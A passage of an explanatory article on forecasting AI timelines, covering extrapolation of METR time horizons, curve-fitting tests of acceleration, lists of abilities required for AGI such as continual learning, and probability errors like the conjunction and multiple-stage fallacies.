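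Cotra's forecasts show how much one new measurement can move an extrapolation. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra had raised the guess to over 100 hours. The work week reported in November is close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast and less than half the March guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it looks like the January forecast was a bit low and the March correction was too large.

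### If each doubling is quicker than the last

A constant doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which would curve the line upward. This can make the forecast date much earlier.

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes 10% less than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

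T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling time is T, all the doubling times add up to 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T. If T is 3.6 months, this takes 36 months. After t months, the horizon is its starting value multiplied by (1 − t/10T) to the power of −6.6, which grows without limit as t approaches 10T. An infinite horizon means that the AI would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length.

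Here is how the two assumptions compare, starting from 16 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months:

| Target, 50% success | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 12 | 11 |
| One work-year | 25 | 19 |
| A hundred work-years | 49 | 27 |
| Infinite | Never | 36 |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the date for a nearby target but affects it a lot for a distant one. The choice among distant targets matters less, because the later doublings are so short. The date is also very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each is only 5% shorter, the horizon takes twenty times T to become infinite, and if each is 20% shorter, it takes only five times T.

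The AI Futures Project gives the main reason to expect this shape. People carry out a twenty-year project by combining skills such as planning, organizing, remembering and learning new things, which work for projects of almost any length. An AI that acquires these general skills might therefore need fewer new abilities to go from one-year projects to 100,000-year projects than from one-second tasks to one-day tasks. *AI 2027* used this argument as part of its case for an early date.

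Cotra also argues that longer software projects are easier to divide among people. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to split, but a month of work usually splits well, and a year of work almost always should be split. If AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager AI could perhaps assign parts of a much larger project to a team of them. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months.

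METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since anyone could divide them up. If most year-long projects can also be divided up, there may be very few tasks that test a one-year horizon.

The speed-up since 2024 could fit either an accelerating curve or a one-time change. AI companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, and METR acknowledged in its 2025 paper that this might be a single boost from easy gains. In that case, the trend line would steepen once as companies adopt the method, then either continue at the new slope or flatten when the gains run out.

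A short run of data can't show whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. With a starting doubling time T of 3.6 months, three constant doublings take 10.8 months, while three shrinking ones take 9.8. To see the difference, a forecaster would have to date each doubling to within a few weeks. But METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is more than two doublings wide.

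Forecasters have drawn opposite lessons from data a few months apart. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, against 185 days in 2024, and judged that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In the same month, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. Six months later, when Opus 4.6 came out, the worry was that forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. This is only weak evidence against ever-shorter doubling times, because the tasks have changed since January.

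### Which curve predicts best?

Time horizon covers a narrow range of tasks, so it helps to check whether other measures have sped up too. Individual benchmarks are bad for this because each one can track progress only for a limited time. Models score close to zero on a new benchmark at first, and eventually they all approach a perfect score.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models over time. It uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to grade exams in which students answer different questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a high score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The points have no meaning outside the scale, so a forecaster can extend the ECI trend to 170 but can't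 say whether a model with that score could replace a programmer.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several math benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

- a straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others
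- a line with at most one bend
- a line with a slowly growing slope
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date

The METR data were already logarithms, so a straight line through them means a constant doubling time, and an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

A curve with more adjustable parts can always fit old data more closely, so Epoch AI scored each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. It fitted the curves to the early models only, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation to the early group and repeated. For time horizon, the early group initially ended in January 2024. The main score was the average error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only major numbered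 releases, and reached the same overall conclusions each time.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across these three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Progress there may not have sped up because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for as much. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

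Epoch AI then checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped single observations, or blocks covering 10% of the days. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the best one on any one measure, so the test couldn't determine a growth rate. This is a serious problem for predicting a date, because two lines with different slopes can look nearly the same as a hyperbola over six months. The two lines imply a faster but constant doubling time, while the hyperbola implies infinite ability on a particular day.

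The test is good evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but not that it is still speeding up. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and math, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

In an earlier, simpler comparison, using models from 2019 to March 2025, METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It didn't fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because the data showed no sign of a slowdown. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling, so the absence of a visible ceiling is only weak evidence that there isn't one nearby.

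### Are the hours on the scale reliable?

The formula for reaching a date assumes that every doubling of task length is an equally big step for an AI. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They hid some groups of tasks and predicted which of the hidden tasks each AI would solve. Their estimates beat a strengthened version of METR's method on all twelve scores they used.

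The flexible curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This mostly changes the estimates for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So the steady rise in METR's graph does seem to reflect a steady rise in ability, but the conversion into human hours is less well supported.

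A forecast needs that translation, but the data for it stop at tasks of about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again for longer tasks. If it is flat between a work-week and a work-year, AI will pass through that range much sooner than the formula predicts. If it is steep, the horizon could seem to stall while AI ability keeps improving at the same rate.

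The time a task takes humans also leaves out much of what makes it difficult. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on a task's length and the AI's ability, an AI's repeated attempts at the same task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. Some tasks suit a particular AI better than others, so repeating the same tasks adds much less information than testing new ones.

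Few of the tasks are long, and of the 31 in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only 5 had lengths based on people METR had timed. The other lengths were estimates. The confidence intervals are therefore widest for the newest models, which are the starting point for any forecast. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, as many as separate a work-month from a work-year, and they would take 13 months on the faster trend or 25 on the slower one.

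The trend's slope is more certain than its starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were all wrong by a typical difference between two people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope, shifting the forecast by about four months on the faster trend or eight on the slower one.

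However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, its figures would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the public data and has asked METR for the records.

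## How does a forecast from a list of required abilities work?

To make a milestone forecast, a forecaster defines a goal, lists the abilities it requires, and crosses off those that AI already has. The forecaster then estimates a date for each remaining ability by judging how hard it will be to build, and combines the dates into one. This judgment is necessary when every model so far scores zero on an ability, because a forecaster can extend a trend only for something that AI already does to some degree.

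The list depends heavily on the event being forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several dates that people call a timeline, including when an AI has some ability, when it changes the physical world, and when people can no longer alter the outcome. Changing the physical world also takes factories and customers, so a forecast of that event needs a longer list than one that covers only abilities.

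### Combining the dates

Suppose AI lacks three abilities that a goal requires. Visual reasoning needs one more year of work, accurate recall needs two, and learning on the job needs four. The forecast then depends on the order of the work:

| Order of the work | Calculation | Years until AI has all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three at the same time | Longest of 1, 2 and 4 | 4 |
| One after another | 1 + 2 + 4 | 7 |
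| Visual reasoning and recall together, then learning on the job | Longest of 1 and 2, plus 4 | 6 |

When developers work on all the abilities at once, only the slowest one affects the date. If visual reasoning takes three years instead of one, the forecast is still four years. If the abilities have to come one after another, the same delay moves the forecast from seven years to nine.

The durations are uncertain. When developers work on all the abilities in parallel, the median date for completing the list can't be earlier than the latest median date for any single ability. It is usually later, because any of the abilities could take longer than expected.

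People often disagree about whether a stage adds its own delay. The AI Futures Project treats the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more AI research, which the superhuman AI researchers would do quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this because they expect a separate obstacle, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. If that obstacle takes three years to overcome however fast AI research goes, the forecaster has to add three years to the date for Superhuman AI Researcher. Tadepalli finds such an obstacle plausible but hasn't studied it closely.

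### Ten abilities, including one with a score of zero

The most detailed public list comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. Their goal is an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They took the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence test results. It has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score:

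| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

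Neither model scored any points on the tests for long-term memory storage, which measure whether an AI can keep what it learns from recent experience. For example, it might have to recall the name of someone it met yesterday, or format a balance sheet to a standard that a user explained earlier in the week.

The total can rise for years without any progress on memory storage, so its trend alone is not enough for a forecast. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% in September 2028 and 100% in early 2029. But an AI with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would still have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

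They also warn about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model can make up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of text each time, such as all the code in a project. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Their definition rightly doesn't count it as memory, but it could still be enough for an employer who only wants the work done.

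In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) turned this list into a forecast. They sorted the missing abilities by the kind of advance each would need: routine research and engineering, a breakthrough as large as the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded routine work would probably be enough for everything except long-term memory storage, which would need one breakthrough.

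Some of those judgments are based on measurements. On a subset of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of memory for physical surroundings, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models score only slightly above chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect routine work to fix this too. They may be right, but they base this on the tendency of abilities to improve together rather than on a trend in IntPhys 2 scores.

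Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the available points on every ability, including memory storage, so progress on the other nine alone wouldn't be enough. When AI Frontiers cross-posted Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja added that the latest models had increased his confidence in both dates.

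The weak point is the step from "one breakthrough" to 2028. To make that step, a forecaster has to estimate how often breakthroughs of this size happen and how likely the next one is to be about memory. The essay gives neither estimate, so the date is mostly Khoja's judgment.

### Putting a number on an ability that AI lacks completely

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) suggests a way to estimate such dates. Erdil agrees that extrapolating trends works well for tasks AI already does somewhat competently. For tasks AI can't do at all, a straight line through scores near zero might put success centuries away, and benchmark scores have never risen in a straight line.

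Erdil starts from the human brain instead, and lists four things that should together be enough to match it on any mental task:

- a computer as fast as the brain
- as much training computation as a brain performs in about 30 years
- as much data as a person takes in while growing up
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so only the algorithm is missing. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, a limit that Erdil gets from thermodynamics. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by early 2025. Erdil assumes that finding the algorithm will take between that total and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each power of ten equally likely.

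If they start from 10³⁰, there are 15 powers of ten left to search. Erdil expects total computation to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them:

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the real figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

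This usefully avoids treating a score of zero as "never", but the answer depends mostly on the upper limit. If human researchers search more efficiently than evolution did, and 10³⁶ operations would certainly be enough, the 20% becomes 3/6, or 50%. Nobody has a good way to choose between those limits.

### Is learning on the job the missing ability?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (June 2025) made the best-known argument for a single missing ability. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by cleaning up transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, but the main problem for him was that they never got better. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and improves over months, while a model forgets everything at the end of a session.

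Users can write longer instructions, but Patel doubts that this can replace practice. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn that way. He therefore thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In December 2025, his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* put human-level continual learning another five to ten years away. It also argued that AI companies were paying for special training in using web browsers and building financial models in Excel, and that most of that training would be a waste if they expected AI to learn on the job soon.

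It also gives an example of why the ability matters. A biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the task depends on how a particular lab prepares its slides, and a job has hundreds of such tasks, so building a training program for each would cost more than it saved.

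People who replied to Patel disputed different parts of this argument. Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects, a blog about language models, that developers don't need to solve continual learning separately, because larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under Patel's June post that reinforcement learning already resembles how people learn at work. AIs need many more examples than people do and are worse at judging their own results, but he saw both as shrinking differences of degree. He also thought something other than learning limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering at the time, AIs did worse than a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or acted badly.

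One *AI 2027* author agreed with Patel about the taxes but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028 instead of 2032. They disagreed about whether the remaining abilities would still take as long to develop once AI could do all the coding. The author expected Superhuman Coder in early 2028 and much faster research after that. For human-like learning to arrive by the end of 2028, developers would have to make four or five years of ordinary progress in less than one year, so research would have to go about five times as fast.

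张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports on a technical problem that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described on a 2026 podcast. When a company keeps updating a model for one task by the usual methods, the model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it preserves more of these abilities but also adds little new knowledge.

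In December 2025, Patel expected AGI, by which he meant AI able to automate 95% of knowledge work, in the next decade or two. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that AI as good as the best human experts in every field was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November 2026, he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

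Patel still doesn't think models can learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve famous math problems but can't be his video editor. But he has changed the order of the list. He now thinks AI can automate AI research before it can learn on the job, and that the automated researchers will then develop this ability. A year earlier he had called that idea "super implausible". He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in mathematics and seeing evidence that it was already speeding up AI research.

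So even if Patel is right that the ability is missing, he may have been wrong to assume that everything else required it. His new date depends on whether AI research is as easy to automate as he thinks.

### Requirements that turn out to be unnecessary

Forecasters have often listed an ability as required because people need it for the task. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

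Economists made a similar mistake about automation. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that a computer can do a task only if a programmer can write rules for every situation, so they expected computers to do best at well-specified problems. As Erdil says, language models now do many tasks for which nobody wrote the rules. Frey and Osborne were partly right about well-specified problems, but for a different reason, which is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

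The same article by Erdil describes a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng made in 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention answering questions, understanding text, generating images, programming or mathematics. Someone who listed future abilities by asking what resembled the AI of 2016 would have missed nearly all the AI abilities that matter now.

Mathematics is a recent case. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, without being able to do either. A forecaster who had listed "asks deep questions" as a requirement for solving such problems would have predicted a date that was too late. Ord could still be right that inventing a new field requires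 this ability.

If developers work on all the listed abilities at once, an unnecessary ability causes an error in the forecast only if it is the last to arrive. Forecasters should therefore check most carefully whether an AI could reach the goal without the ability that sets their date.

### Requirements that nobody has noticed yet

A list can also be too short. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. People had thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning would be enough for AGI, but AI acquired all three without becoming AGI. Patel predicted that by 2030 there would be great progress on continual learning, but another gap would have appeared.

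John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar worry. 张 reports that when Patel asked what would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036, Schulman described a cycle in which each new model seems astonishing at first but slow-witted after some use. He thought this cycle might repeat more times than people expect. Even so, he forecasts that AI will be better than top experts at all computer-based mental work in perhaps three or four years.

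One simple way to estimate the chance that a list is complete is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next try at (past successes + 1) / (past tries + 2). If Patel's three abilities count as three failed attempts to name the last gap, the chance that the next list is complete is 1/5, or 20%. Three cases are too few for a serious estimate, and the gaps may be running out as AI closes them. But the result suggests that a forecaster who puts the chance of a complete list at 90% needs a reason why this list is better than the earlier ones.

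### How the wording changes the list

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 69 years later for "every occupation" (2116) than for "every task" (2047). The questionnaire suggests that the two wordings led people to imagine different lists of required abilities.

Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were also asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They may have pictured a long list of jobs and given a date for the one that would take longest to automate, while people who answered about "every task" could picture a single very capable machine.

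The answers about occupations also change greatly from one survey to the next. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of full automation of labor within 122 years, or by around 2138. That date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, 48 years earlier. Such a large change in one year suggests that few respondents had a firm date in mind.

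### What makes a milestone useful

People have to be able to observe whether AI has reached a milestone. Patel's tax example easily meets this standard, because anyone can check whether the AI collected the receipts, chased the invoices and filed the form. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six requirements, including generalization and reliability, and says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to test without a pass mark for each requirement. By one reasonable measure of reliability, METR's 80% time horizon, models have made a lot of progress.

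Even a careful definition can leave room for argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the ten-ability definition for specifying whom it compares AI with, but notes that it leaves unclear whether performance with prompting is enough. Suppose a model recalls yesterday's conversation only because a user told it to consult its notes. Examiners might disagree about whether to give it points for memory.

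A milestone also has to be necessary for the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues make long-term memory necessary for AGI by including it in their definition. They separately define "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without people, and say that such strategically important systems might come before or after AGI. A low score on their test doesn't show whether Recursive AI needs long-term memory, which is an empirical question.

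Finally, forecasters should fix the milestone before they know the result. Patel defends revising milestones in some cases, because people learn what a job requires by watching AI fail at it. That is a good reason to write a new list of abilities, but the old forecast should still count as a hit or a miss. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel records two of Erdil's predictions for 2027 that people can check this way: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

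Continual learning especially needs a pass mark set in advance, because it will probably arrive gradually. Patel expects companies to release early, flawed versions under that name years before AI learns as well as a person. His 2025 test was whether an AI video editor, after six months, would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor, so an AI that remembers only a few of his preferences would not pass.

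## Does a long list of required abilities make a short timeline unlikely?

A forecaster with a list of required abilities can multiply their probabilities to get the chance that all of them arrive in time only if the abilities are independent, and AI abilities generally aren't. Suppose AI needs ten more abilities by some date, and each has an 80% chance of arriving in time. Multiplying gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which makes a short timeline look unlikely even though each ability will probably arrive.

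### The chain rule

The rule for combining any number of events extends the two-event formula for the house buyer:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

By the chain rule, the probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later event given all the earlier ones. This holds whether or not the events are related.

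Suppose the forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI research goes well, in which case each of the ten abilities has a 98% chance of arriving in time. There is a 30% chance that it goes badly, and then each ability has only a 38% chance. Any single ability still has an 80% chance overall:

0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 38% = 80%

But the chance of getting all ten is much higher than 11%:

0.7 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.38¹⁰ = 57%

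Almost all of the 57% comes from the world where research goes well. The chain rule gives the same answer, because each ability that arrives is evidence that research is going well, which makes the next one more likely:

| Abilities that have arrived | Chance of the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 9 | 98% |

Someone who multiplies 80% ten times has used the first row for every step.

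If each of ten abilities has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all ten could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the abilities are related. It is 80% if they always arrive or fail together. If exactly two of the ten always fail, and each is equally likely to be one of the two, every ability still has an 80% chance but the chance of getting them all is zero.

AI abilities tend to arrive together because they have common causes. A larger training run or a better algorithm usually improves many abilities at once, and AI that helps researchers write code speeds up experiments on any topic. Seven of the ten scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' test rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

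The other three scores, including long-term memory storage, didn't change. So the correlation is far from perfect, and it should be weaker for abilities that depend on different things. For example, robots need factories, which better language models don't directly provide. Progress on one ability can also slow progress on another, since a company that puts its best researchers and chips into one problem has fewer left for the others. A forecaster who thinks the last missing ability needs its own breakthrough shouldn't give it a 98% chance just because the first nine went well.

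### Detailed stories seem too probable

People sometimes overestimate the probability of a conjunction and sometimes underestimate it. The better-known mistake is to judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, which *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) named the conjunction fallacy.

In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous experiment, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) reports that more than 85% of participants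 ranked it higher. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right.

They also tested forecasts by asking 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, about events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

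Adding a requirement more than tripled the forecast. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version. An experiment with 245 students had a similar result. They put the probability of a flood in North America that drowned more than a thousand people at 2.2%, and the probability of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

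Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because a cause makes the outcome easier to believe. They think people judge how likely relations are to break down if there is an invasion, and don't discount enough for the chance that there is no invasion. Another of their experiments supports this. In it, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was changed so that one man had the heart attack and a different man was over 55, the share fell to 29%.

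The size of the effect depends on the events. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which the error rate was as high as 85% when one event was improbable and the other probable, but only 10% when both were improbable. They attribute the errors to random noise in memory rather than to judgments of resemblance. Whichever explanation is right, scenarios about the near future of AI often look like the high-error case, because they combine a surprising central event with many plausible details, such as companies racing each other and governments getting worried.

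Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* warns futurists that adding detail to a history of the future can make it sound more plausible while making it less probable. About a decade later, Yudkowsky warned about the opposite mistake, in which listing many required steps makes an outcome seem less likely than it is.

### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by listing six stages he would have to survive: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the narrowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the party's endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's conclusion that a 50% chance at each stage gives Trump about a 2% chance overall. Silver wrote that Trump was "almost certainly doomed, sooner or later".

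By March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

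Yudkowsky describes three ways people go wrong when they multiply the probabilities of required stages. They use unconditional probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. They forget that there may be another way to reach the outcome without some of the stages. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages can push the product as low as they like, which will tempt a motivated skeptic to add more.

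Silver's main mistake was probably the first. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than pundits thought, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with about a 46% chance of surviving each. Before the race began, his chance of surviving any given stage would still be 50%, but his chance of surviving all six would be about 6%, four times what you get by multiplying six 50% chances together. Once he had survived four stages, his chance of surviving the last two would be 59%.

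Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities don't adjust them enough. When they imagine Trump winning four stages, they don't revise their view of Republican voters as much as they would if they watched it happen and had to work out what they had misunderstood.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) describes a simple check that Silver could have done in 2015. There were 17 candidates, and each had to attract attention, survive scrutiny and win delegates. If the same argument gives each of them a 2% chance, the total is 34%, but one of them was almost certain to win. Trump was also leading the polls, so it would be odd to give him less than an equal share, about 6%.

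Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but Silver came to think it was. Morris (2016) reports that Silver's estimate was still only 12% or 13% in early January. Silver's review that May, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), concluded that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. The middle of that range, 12.5%, requires an average of 71% per stage instead of 50%. A six-stage product is so sensitive that raising each stage by about twenty percentage points makes the answer eight times as high.

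### Is it really a fallacy?

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman multiplied the chances of avoiding each of a long list of possible failures and concluded that cryonics probably wouldn't work. Yudkowsky called this "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. He said he had looked for other routes to revival and found them all much less likely. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

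Kaufman thinks the method is good. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and it works much better than guessing the final number directly. He says two examples are not enough to show that a method usually fails. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post relays a recollection from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

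Kaufman is right that multiplying probabilities isn't a fallacy. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the answer is wrong, either one of the probabilities is wrong or one of the stages isn't necessary. But conditional probabilities are easier to find in the business example than in AI forecasting. If 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 200 put something in their basket and 60 of those pay, the shop can calculate that 30% of the people who fill a basket go on to pay. That figure is automatically conditional because it includes only the people who got that far. Nobody can count the worlds in which AI has learned to do research and see how many also have good robots.

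Kaufman concedes that it's hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust fully. A comment on Yudkowsky's post applies this to cryonics. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a patient would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Someone would then probably also be working on revival, so almost all of the later probabilities would have to change.

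### The same mistake in reverse

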